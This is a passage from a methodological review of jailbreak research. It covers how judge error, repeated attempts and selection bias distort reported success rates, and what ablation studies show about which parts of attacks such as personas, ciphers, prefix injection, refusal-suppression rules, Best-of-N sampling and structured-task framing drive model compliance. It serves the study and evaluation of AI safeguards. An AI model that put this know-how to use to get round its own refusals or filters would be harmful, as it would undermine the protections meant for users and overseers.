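The comparison between types does not isolate the effect of ciphers. Zhu and colleagues tagged every jailbreak with one or more of six mechanisms: encoding, prompt injection, persona, disguised output, demonstrations and optimised strings. 13 of the 19 cipher jailbreaks have at least one tag besides encoding. Length is another confound, because jailbreaks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69), with or without a cipher.

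The losses may also be larger in real use. The questions were multiple choice, and five of the ten ways of asking gave the answer options in plain text, so a model that had failed to decode the question could still make a reasonable guess. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked as an agent on open-ended tasks, and nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average.

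A cipher's measured contribution to a jailbreak can change from one model to another even if its effect on refusal does not. A weak model and a stronger one may stop refusing equally often, but the weak one may produce nonsense while the stronger one answers correctly. The nonsense counts as success only if success is defined as not refusing.

A high rate of getting past safeguards doesn't establish harmful compliance either. Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for a prefix that causes a separate filter to miss harmful content. It got 92 to 100% of exchanges about harmful biology past Anthropic's filter, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy on the harmless questions. But the 92 to 100% figure is the share of exchanges the filter let through, regardless of what the model answered.

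### Errors by automatic judges

Most studies have too many answers for people to read, so they rely on an automatic judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

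Suppose that a persona and a translation each really succeed on 20% of requests. The judge recognises 90% of the successes in both cases. It wrongly flags 5% of the failed answers to the persona, but 30% of the failed answers to the translation, because it mistakes garbled text for compliance. The measured rates are then

persona: 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%

translation: 0.90 × 20% + 0.30 × 80% = 42%

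The translation appears 20 points more effective than the persona, but the whole difference is judge error. If the judge instead missed half of the real successes in the translated answers and counted only 5% of the failures as successes, the translation would score 14% and look worse than the persona.

Judge error does less harm when the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the same for every component. It then multiplies each difference in percentage points, including an interaction, by TPR − FPR, which is 0.85 for the persona's judge, so effects shrink but keep their order. A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still have different error rates on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems with the same true success rate of 50%, but reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

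An experimenter can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers for each component and then working backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the translation this gives (42 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 20%.

Automated judges make different errors on different attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (roughly 22%), even though they counted any evident attempt to comply as harmful, however inaccurate the answer. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers, and their accuracy varied with both the attack and the target model.

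This result may differ from StrongREJECT's good results in 2024 because the samples were very different. The newer sample left out everything the first judge had labeled safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also included attacks that try thousands of prompts per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

Judging answers in languages other than English raises further problems. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had two models sort the same answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. Neither model labelled any English answers invalid, but of about 315 Swahili answers, one labelled 94 invalid and the other 71. A model that knows a language well can still judge safety poorly in it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model that did best on a Korean knowledge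 test was the worst judge of safety on a set of Korean prompts.

Translating the answers into English before judging them may not help, since *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found in preliminary tests that judging was more accurate without translation. That study reports only the share of unsafe answers, so a low rate could mean that the model refused or that it failed to understand the request. The cipher experiments in a later section have the same ambiguity. Encoded answers are easier to handle because the experimenter can decode them before the judge sees them, as Zhu and colleagues did in their agent test.

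Using several judges corrects only some scoring errors. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 against four families of attack, and confirmed a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. This should remove many false positives, and using the same panel for all three models makes the comparison fairer. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges were nearly unanimous but wrong, and a panel that rechecks only apparent successes can't find successes that the first judge missed.

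### One attempt or many

Most success rates count requests rather than attempts, so a request counts as broken if any attempt at it succeeds. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a component raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1% to 3%. With one attempt per request, its effect is 2 percentage points. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 39.5% to 78.2%, so the effect is nearly 39 points. With 400 attempts, both chances are above 98%, and the effect is less than 2 points.

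Judge errors build up in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successful, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works would have a reported success rate of 39.5% after 50 attempts. A real 1% chance of success per attempt would produce the same rate.

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes small random changes to the text of a request until one version works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) report 78% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 versions and 41% with 100, compared with 0.6% for a single plain request. They read every flagged answer, so judge errors can't account for the high rates, but they counted partial answers as successes. Checking flagged answers matters for this attack because, in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of any attack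 before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

The fair baseline for altered requests is the plain request repeated equally often. If 10,000 altered requests are compared with one plain request, the result also reflects the extra attempts. Hughes and colleagues used the repeated baseline with 500 attempts per request. On GPT-4o, the altered versions succeeded for 56% of the harmful requests, about 22 times the baseline. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their success rate was only 3.5 times the baseline.

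Sometimes repetition alone achieves almost as much as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B by asking plain questions 50 times each at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the questions were not really harmful, so 83% overstates how easily repetition gets harmful answers from the model.

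Their experiments also show that a change can affect one outcome and not the other. Over most of the range they tested, raising the temperature left the single-attempt success rate at about 20% but increased the success rate over 49 attempts. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance slightly above zero on others, and those small chances add up over many attempts.

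For the same reason, the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that random alterations did worse than a rival attack on GPT-4.1 mini with one attempt, but better with 15. They assume that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which every attempt has failed then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests have a p close to zero. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that this model did not fit an attack made of several parts. That attack succeeded on almost every attempt for some requests, only rarely for others, and never in 100 attempts for many.

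An attacker who needs reliable answers cares how often every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only in that case, so more attempts lower the success rate instead of raising it. Counting a request as broken after any one success can give a very different rate for Best-of-N, because Hughes and colleagues found that prompts that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many comparisons still leave the number of attempts unequal, and proposes giving every attack the same budget of calls to the target model. An experiment on components can do this easily, as long as the bare request gets the full budget too.

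## Statistical studies of large collections of jailbreak attempts

An easy way to look for the parts of a jailbreak that matter is to gather many attempts, label what each one contains and compare the labels with the outcomes. A collection can cover more techniques than anyone could test separately, including some that no experimenter would have thought of. But nobody assigned the parts at random, so a part may appear in many successful prompts only because people tend to use it alongside another part that works.

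### What people try and what succeeds

Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 conversations from a challenge in which 48 master's students had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students succeeded in 185 conversations. The researchers then labelled the techniques in every conversation by hand.

Of the 331 combined attacks that used role play, the most common technique, 240 told the model to act as some other AI. The wider family that includes role play was also the most popular, but it did not have the highest success rate. (One conversation can count under several families.)

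| Family of techniques | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, false premises and gradual escalation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Personas and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
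| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

In combined attacks, prefix injection, which often dictates the first words of the answer, stood out with a success rate of 31.1%, though that represents only 19 successful conversations. The best pair of techniques worked in 6 of 20 conversations, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

These rates also depend on what the students were trying to do. One of the challenge's nine tasks, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), had a success rate of 48%. A technique that students used mostly on that task would look effective even if it did nothing. Of the 185 successes, 94 came from attacks on rules or secrets in the system prompt, which are closer to prompt injections than to jailbreaks.

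Giarrusso and colleagues conclude that techniques raise the success rate significantly, and the gap between 15.1% with a technique and 6.4% without one suggests the same. But the conversations without a technique are not a proper control group. Students may have asked directly when a task looked easy and added techniques only after a direct request failed. The conversations with techniques would then contain the harder cases, and the table would understate the techniques' effect.

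### How selection distorts the comparison

Selection can also exaggerate an effect, because people choose combinations that they expect to work. Take the invented persona and output instruction from earlier, without the encoding. The bare request succeeds 2% of the time, the persona alone 5%, the output instruction alone 10% and the pair 40%. Suppose that nine in ten prompts with the persona also contain the output instruction, but only one in ten prompts without the persona does. Then

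prompts with the persona: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%

prompts without it: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

The persona adds 3 points without the output instruction and 30 points with it. The simple comparison gives 33.7 points, which is more than the persona adds in either context.

An analyst can separate the persona's effect from the output instruction's by comparing prompts with and without the persona, first among prompts that have the output instruction and then among those that lack it. This works only if someone has labelled the output instruction and the collection contains enough prompts with each combination. If everyone who used the persona also used the output instruction, no calculation could separate their effects. An analyst also can't adjust for something nobody recorded, such as the writer's skill. Public collections are also biased because people are more likely to share prompts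 that worked.

FAR.AI's tests, described at the start, directly measure how strong the effect of selection can be. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compare 1,000 random combinations of the building blocks with 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) assembled from the same pool. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

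The expert knew which blocks to choose. The five that the expert favoured most, relative to chance, all raised the success rate in the random set, where the blocks varied independently. Five that the expert left out had little effect there or a negative one. This selection is sensible for an attacker, but it makes the expert's prompts poor evidence about the blocks, because the useful ones repeatedly appear together and the useless ones hardly appear at all.

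Selection distorted comparisons between targets much less. The ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and five domains ranked in almost the same order by the expert's success rates as by the random ones (rank correlation 0.93). A collection of expert attacks may therefore be a fair guide to where models are weak, even if it is unreliable for identifying which parts of the prompts are responsible.

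### How much independent evidence a collection contains

Large collections often contain fewer independent observations than their size suggests. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 red-teamers write 726 prompts, half of them with images, and sent each prompt to four models. Seventeen people then rated the answers, which produced 47,408 ratings. Van Doren and Ford analysed them with a mixed-effects regression, roughly of this form:

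log odds of a harmful rating = effect of the model + effect of the strategy + other known factors + the prompt's own deviation + the rater's own deviation

The standard errors were 0.07 to 0.08 for differences between models, but 0.41 to 0.80 for differences between strategies. Every prompt went to all four models, so the researchers could compare models on the same prompts. But each prompt had only one strategy label, so they had to compare strategies across different prompts. More ratings of the same prompts would barely reduce the standard errors for strategies. The prompts also came in matched pairs, one with an image and one without, so there were only 363 separate ideas.

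Prompts that used the same strategy varied widely in how likely they were to succeed. Other things being equal, a prompt one standard deviation above the average had nearly seven times the odds of success. Role play had about four times the odds of the reference strategy, which was adding noise or distractions, with an uncertainty range of about two to nine times. Van Doren and Ford also name refusal suppression and strategic framing as effective, but their regression does not clearly distinguish either from the reference strategy. The highest estimated chance of success was 60%, for a leftover category of 14 prompts that mostly combined strategies. The 95% interval for that estimate is 13 to 94%.

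### Learning a causal graph from 35,000 attempts

In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to identify what causes jailbreaks to succeed, not just what is associated with success. They combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the 5,000 prompts to seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen.

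A language model sorted the answers into five types, which can overlap: harmful, warning, refusal, positive guidance and neutral. "Harmful" is the "unsafe text" outcome from the previous section. It covers any potentially harmful or inappropriate content, judged by Chinese laws and values. One of the paper's examples is a crude insult about a pop singer.

Pan and colleagues also labelled each prompt with 37 readable features, using fixed rules for some and GPT-4o for others. Twenty-seven of the features describe devices in three families, which the paper calls encryption, hijacking and setting. The other ten are general properties such as template length, number of task steps, amount of background information and commanding tone.

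Their system, Causal Analyst, then learns a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Inferring such a graph from data without running experiments is called causal discovery. Judea Pearl's notation shows what the method has to bridge:

association = P(harmful answer | feature present) − P(harmful answer | feature absent)

causal effect = P(harmful answer | do(add feature)) − P(harmful answer | do(remove feature))

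The data contain only the association, so any causal conclusion depends on assumptions about how the data arose.

Causal Analyst uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict which types of answer a prompt will get. The model also turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which the system multiplies by the feature labels and the predicted answer types. The result goes to DAG-GNN, a neural method for causal discovery, which represents all the possible arrows among the 42 variables (37 features and five answer types) as a 42 × 42 matrix A of weights.

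In the simplest version of this method, every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some variation Z of its own:

X = AᵀX + Z, and therefore Z = (I − Aᵀ)X

DAG-GNN adds neural networks so that the relationships need not be linear. It compresses the data into Z, reconstructs X from it, and adjusts A to make the reconstruction as good as possible. A second condition keeps the graph free of loops:

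trace[(I + αA∘A)ᵐ] − m = 0

where m is the number of variables, α is a positive constant and A∘A squares each weight. The left side adds up the weighted loops in the graph and is zero only when there are none. Because the condition is smooth, the computer can improve the whole graph gradually instead of searching through an astronomical number of possible graphs. At the end, the method drops arrows with small weights.

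Pan and colleagues also ruled out most arrows in advance. Within each family, arrows may run only from broad categories to narrower ones, for instance from "character setting" to "positive character". No arrow may connect one family with another. Any device may affect the general properties and the answer types, but they can't affect a device. These rules leave 628 of the 1,764 entries in the matrix. The assumption that prompts affect answers and not the reverse is reasonable, but it means that Pan and colleagues did not infer the direction of those arrows from the data. An arrow from a category to its subcategory reflects a definition rather than a discovery about language models.

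They ran two older methods under the same kind of constraints.

| Method | How it finds arrows | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Tests whether two variables are still associated after accounting for others | 174 |
| Causal Analyst | Fits loop-free weights that best reconstruct the data | 213 |
| DirectLiNGAM | Works out a causal order, assuming linear effects and non-Gaussian noise | 381 |

The PC graph is contained in Causal Analyst's, which is contained in DirectLiNGAM's. Pan and colleagues consider PC's graph too sparse and DirectLiNGAM's too dense, and present Causal Analyst's as the best balance. But the true graph is unknown, so a middling number of arrows doesn't show that a graph is accurate. Agreement between the methods is also weak evidence, because they use the same data and usually assume that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables. In addition, PC used a test designed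 for roughly normally distributed variables, while 38 of the 42 variables are categorical.

*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 28 attacks and 12 defences and includes well-known graphs of how they depend on each other. The arrows have a different meaning in these graphs, where they show that one method's design does better or worse than another's. They are based on comparisons of published methods rather than on labelled attempts, so they describe how attack research has developed and not what makes a model comply.

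### Are the direct causes really causes?

Pan and colleagues list five main direct causes of harmful answers: the encryption family, a positive character (a persona with idealised traits), a background task, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. The same five are the main direct causes of warnings. Four of them are also on the list for refusals, and a background task is on the list for all five answer types. A feature could make some answers more likely and others less likely, but the lists do not give the direction of any effect. The lists also rank causes by how often they occur together with the answer type, which favours common features. Scrambled characters are described in the text as a direct cause of harmful answers, but are listed only under positive guidance.

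The sample is also much smaller than 35,000 for this purpose. The features mostly describe the template, and there are only 100 templates, each with 350 outcomes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of such a sample as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of outcomes, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes from the same template. With a modest correlation of 0.1 the effective size is about 975, and with 0.3 it is about 331. Pan and colleagues split their training and test data by answer type rather than by template, so the same templates almost certainly appear in both. Their system's good score at predicting answers (0.81 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect) therefore doesn't show that it would work on new templates.

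With so few templates, the effects of features that occur together are hard to separate. Every template with a positive character by definition also has a character setting. It probably has more background information too, because the character has to be described. The request can also change with the template, because some templates insert the harmful topic as a question and others as an opinion for the model to repeat. The graph has no variable for the request or for which of the seven models answered.

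Some of the arrows between features are odd as causal claims. One path in the paper runs from containing a question to the number of languages, then to template length, a commanding tone and finally a harmful answer. It is hard to see how a question in a prompt could add languages to it. A writer chooses these features, so the arrows between them more plausibly describe how the 100 templates happen to be written.

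Pan and colleagues checked their graph by shuffling the data so that features no longer matched the answers, then training the system again. The graph shrank from 213 arrows to 78, which they take as evidence that the original captures genuine causal dependencies. The drop does show that the system responds to real patterns in the data, but it doesn't show that those patterns are causal, because shuffling removes every association between features and answers, causal or not. If skilled writers tended to use positive characters and also wrote better prompts in other ways, the resulting arrow would disappear just as a causal one would.

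The shuffled graph also differs from the original by 135 arrows, the same number that disappeared, so the 78 remaining arrows were all in the original. More than a third of the original arrows therefore don't depend on how the models answered. A stricter check would move each template's 350 outcomes together to another template, which would show how many arrows can arise by chance from only 100 templates.

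### Rewriting prompts as a partial experiment

Changing a feature and retesting the prompt would give better evidence, and Pan and colleagues did something close to this. They trained a model to rewrite prompts to strengthen the features shown as direct causes in the graph. They tested this method on their own prompts and on two public sets of harmful requests.

| Target model | Their own prompts | StrongREJECT | TwinBreak |
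|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.7% → 28.0% | 6.7% → 12.8% | 12.0% → 18.7% |
| Baichuan2 | 35.6% → 38.8% | 0% → 12.8% | 11.0% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3 | 14.3% → 15.1% | 1.7% → 3.6% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| GLM4 | 34.9% → 38.1% | 10.0% → 17.7% | 24.0% → 29.9% |

All twelve rates rose, although the changes on Llama 3 were tiny. Pan and colleagues also padded prompts to almost the same length with meaningless tokens. On Qwen, this gave a rate of 23.8% or 24.7%, depending on the padding, compared with 28.0% for the rewritten prompts. On Llama 3, it slightly lowered the rate. Length alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and something in the rewriting probably makes these models more likely to produce harmful answers.

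But Pan and colleagues did not use the same method to strengthen features that the graph does not identify as direct causes. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether the graph added anything. The results also combine all the targeted features, so they can't show whether the positive character, the task steps or the background information was responsible. A rewrite can also easily change several things at once. In the paper's example, the rewrite meant to add task steps also changed an output instruction.

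Pan and colleagues did test their defensive tool, which extracts the underlying request from a disguised prompt, with and without the graph. The version with the graph matched the reference requests better, with an average overlap score of 21.7 out of 100 against 16.2. Knowing which features usually occur together could help with that task even if none of the arrows were causal.

### Why the target model matters

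Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Jailbreak Foundry* that models can differ sharply in their weaknesses, which makes pooling seven models into one graph more of a problem. They used AI agents to turn published papers into working versions of 30 attacks, whose success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. They then ran every attack against the same ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. Because every model faced every attack, the choice of attacks could not differ between models and bias the comparison.

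Attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code or a specification, had the highest average success rate, at 66.0%. On GPT-5.1 they succeeded 65.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for attacks that obscured the request and had the model reconstruct it. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the formal attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time. Testing only one of these two models would therefore have suggested either that formal structure is a major cause of failure or that it is almost irrelevant, depending on the model chosen.

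Average success rates can also hide serious weaknesses. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, and the average success rate was 9.1%, but one attack that used step-by-step reconstruction succeeded 82% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, and the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0 to 94%.

The best way to search for a working prompt also depended on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that revised their prompts in response to the model's answers succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generated several candidates and kept the best. On GPT-5.1, the attacks that revised their prompts succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those that kept the best of several candidates.

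These averages are less informative about individual parts, because each attack combines several. The figure for formal structure comes from only three attacks, all of which build a single prompt without searching. Five of the six attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's answers also wrap the request in a story, role or other context, so the results can't separate the effects of wrapping and revising. Fang and colleagues also ran each attack with the settings from its own paper, so some had more attempts than others.

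## Ablations: removing one part of an attack at a time

An experimenter who controls the prompts doesn't have to worry about which parts people tend to use together. The most common design in papers that introduce an attack is to run the whole attack, remove one part, run the rest on the same requests and report how far the success rate falls, which is the leave-one-out effect defined earlier. An attack with five parts needs only six versions of the prompt, and because only the prompt changes, the removal must have caused any fall larger than chance. It is harder to tell which property of the removed text mattered.

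### Altering an instruction instead of deleting it

Wei and colleagues tested their simple attacks on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. For two of the attacks, they made a control prompt by changing only the key instruction. The first attack requires the answer to open with an agreeable phrase, which the control replaces with a neutral greeting. The second attack sets rules that exclude the usual wording of refusals, and its control reverses those rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers.

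| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Neutral greeting (control) | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Rules against refusing | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Inverted rules (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules about writing style | 22% | 25% | 69% |

The greeting version still demands that the response start with particular words, so the gap suggests that the choice of words matters, as the competing-objectives account predicts. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agreeable opening succeeded on 9 requests and the greeting on 1. On GPT-4, the counts were 7 and 2, which is weak evidence by itself. Even if both requests that succeeded with the greeting also succeeded with the agreeable opening, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.06. On Claude, both versions failed every time, so the comparison provides no evidence about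 the opening on that model.

The inverted rules keep the format of the attack but also push the model towards refusing, which may exaggerate the difference. A list of rules unrelated to refusals would be a fairer control. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this as a separate attack, using rules about writing style in the same format. It did about as well as the original rules on GPT-4 and better on the other two models, so the rules don't have to mention refusals to work. Wei and colleagues think that style rules make a professionally worded refusal less likely. Alternatively, any strict list of rules may draw the model into following instructions. Testing equally strict rules that left the model free to refuse in its usual words would help distinguish these explanations.

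They also built three combined prompts, each of which added something to the one before. The last addition asked for website content and constrained its format. On a set of 32 requests, leaving it out lowered the success rate on GPT-4 from 94% to 69%, a fall of 25 percentage points, but on Claude the rate rose from 81% to 84%. When they tested GPT-4 on 317 other requests, with and without the addition, the fall was only 7 points (93% to 86%). Sample size may not fully explain the difference, since the requests also differed, but an ablation on 32 requests can give a misleading idea of how much a part matters.

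### Separating structure from wording

*BreakFun*, by Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025), gives a more detailed ablation of an attack that presents a harmful request as a structured technical task. The attack has three main parts: the structure, an innocent framing, and a long set of instructions meant to distract the model. The structure's field names also hint at the content the attacker wants. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas counted an answer as a success only if the model didn't refuse and gave specific, usable detail, and three people checked every answer. The rates below are averages over three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B.

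| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 94% |
| Without the innocent framing | 86% |
| One generic structure for all topics | 74% |
| Without the distraction | 72% |
| Structure kept, but with neutral names | 66% |
| Without the structure | 35% |

Removing the structure lowers the rate by 59 points but also removes the names, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Using neutral names instead separates them, because this version keeps the structure and roughly the same length and still makes sense as a prompt. Replacing the names lowers the rate by 28 points, and removing the structure as well lowers it by another 31.

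In the control with neutral names, the models often still carried out the task but filled the structure with harmless content. The names therefore seem to affect the content of the answer more than they prevent a refusal. An experimenter who only searched the answers for refusal phrases might have concluded that the names hardly mattered.

The split into 28 and 31 points depends on removing the names first. The ablation did not test a prompt with the suggestive names in ordinary sentences and no structure. If that prompt succeeded 80% of the time, adding the structure would raise the success rate by only 14 points, but if it succeeded 35% of the time, the increase would be 59 points.

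The 22 points for the distraction are also ambiguous, because that part of the prompt includes a demand for a complete, detailed example. Removing it could make the answers vaguer without causing more refusals, and the strict definition of success would count both vague answers and refusals as failures. Reporting the two separately for each version would show which one increased.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tried to confirm the role of the structure with a different task, in which three models judged whether the attack's prompts were harmful. The judges flagged 50 to 70% of them. When instructed to write out all the readable text in the prompt first, they flagged 87 to 100%. The same instructions without the writing-out step raised the original rates by only 2 to 11 points. This is decent evidence that the structure makes the harmful request harder to spot. But the judges could still see the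 original prompt, so the experiment added a step without removing the structure. Giving only the written-out text to a fresh judge would be a cleaner test.

### One ablation, several answers

How much a part matters can change completely from one model to another. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking?*, tested an attack that combined a framing, some demonstrations and a slight rewording of the request, using 120 requests on seven models. They removed the demonstrations and the rewording separately, and also removed both together, which few ablations do.

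| Version of the attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Vicuna 13B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 84.2% | 90.8% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Without the rewording | 55.0% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| Without the demonstrations | 9.2% | 94.2% | 81.7% | 96.7% |
| Without either (framing only) | 6.7% | 10.8% | 54.2% | 98.3% |
| Plain request | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1.7% |

On Qwen2, removing either part alone makes almost no difference, so both would have looked useless in a standard ablation. Removing both lowers the attack's success by 80 points. The parts are redundant because either one is enough to make the framing work.

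Zheng and colleagues noticed that Qwen2 complied slightly more often without the demonstrations, and suggested that harmful material in them might trigger the model's defences. But the increase is only four requests out of 120, and the temperature setting makes answers vary, so it could easily be chance. Without the rewording, the demonstrations raise the compliance rate from 10.8% to 90.0%, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

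On Llama, the parts depend on each other instead. Removing the rewording lowers the success rate by 29 points, and removing the demonstrations lowers it by 75. These drops add up to 104 points, more than the success rate of the entire attack. The rewording adds only 2.5 points to the framing alone, but 29 when the demonstrations are also present.

On GLM-4, the framing succeeded almost every time by itself, so the other parts could add almost nothing. On the three commercial models, the framing alone succeeded 82.5 to 94.2% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the framing plays a crucial role across multiple models, and give GLM-4 and the commercial models as examples. But on Llama and Qwen2, the framing alone raised the rate by less than 10 points. They also never removed the framing while keeping the other two parts. Its effect therefore isn't comparable with those of the demonstrations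 and the rewording, which were measured by removing each from the full attack.

### Finding redundant and dependent parts

Removing one part at a time can't by itself show whether parts are redundant or depend on each other. In an extreme case of dependence, Wei and colleagues found that an encoding attack's success rate on Claude fell from 38% to 3% or less when they removed either of its two halves. Measured this way, each half appears to account for nearly the whole effect.

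With two parts, the remedy is to test one more prompt that lacks both. With more parts, an experimenter can remove pairs they suspect, or look for the gaps between solo and leave-one-out effects described earlier. The complete solution is to test every combination. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for three parts of role-play prompts, keeping the wording and order of the remaining text fixed.

Testing every combination sometimes turns out to be unnecessary. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Only one of the eleven interactions was distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance would produce, so leave-one-out results would have been nearly right. But showing this required testing the other combinations, and the results on Llama and Qwen2 suggest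 that the parts of a jailbreak often interact more than these features did.

### Length and coherence

Removing a part also shortens the prompt and sometimes affects its coherence. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that fill a very long prompt with demonstrations, replacing the harmful examples with harmless ones or meaningless text while keeping the length the same. On Llama models, the replacements worked about as well as the harmful examples, and often better. Someone who had only deleted the examples would probably have attributed the effect to their harmful content, when it came largely from length.

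These prompts were up to 128,000 tokens long, so the result may not apply to a short persona or scenario. The effect of length also depended on the instruction before the examples, and attack success sometimes fell as the prompt grew. Still, the result shows why replacing part of a prompt with text of equal length is better than deleting it.

Meaningless text is an imperfect replacement because it differs from real text in more than its meaning. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced harmless demonstrations with random text, which changed the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B 79% as much as the real demonstrations did. Ovcharov attributes that share to length but acknowledges that random text also has unusual vocabulary and no normal syntax. He suggests shuffled or wrongly labelled demonstrations as finer controls. For a persona, the bland version suggested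 earlier would work if it were the same length as the original.

An experimenter can check whether the model still answers coherently by running every version of the prompt on harmless requests too. Wei and colleagues did this with a single harmless question. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to answer it under any of their three combined prompts, and most of its answers to the harmful requests were unclear rather than refusals. Those prompts had evidently confused the model, so their low success rates are weak evidence about its safety training. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful request.

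Poor controls are also a problem outside jailbreak research. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines published ablations of components that give a model information about what the data in a table mean. A control counted as adequate only if it removed that component and left the other information, the input format, the model and the training procedure unchanged. Of 18 claims that a component improved predictions, only one had a control that clearly met this standard. Eleven did not, and the descriptions of the other six were too vague to judge. The sample came from nine studies and wasn't meant to represent the whole field, but the standard would suit jailbreak papers too.

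### Ceilings and small differences

The GLM-4 results show the ceiling problem described earlier. An experimenter can avoid this by trying harder requests or a more resistant model, or by weakening the rest of the attack until it succeeds about half the time. If the full attack never works, the experimenter needs a more vulnerable model or a stronger version of the attack.

A small fall also doesn't prove that a part is useless. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how large a difference to ignore. The experimenter can then claim that two versions are equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and removing the part changes the outcome of one request in ten, equally often in each direction. The interval then fits within the margin only with more than 150 requests,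 and most of the comparisons above used fewer.

### Parts that the authors didn't think to remove

People who design an attack usually test only the parts they invented. Other features of the prompt may account for much of the attack's success, but the ablation doesn't test them. For example, the template that creates the framing in Zheng and colleagues' attack also tells the model how to begin its answer. Wei and colleagues had already found that such an instruction can be effective by itself, but no condition in the ablation isolates it. A better ablation would divide the whole prompt by function, preferably using a list that someone else drew up, and test the familiar techniques along with the new ones.

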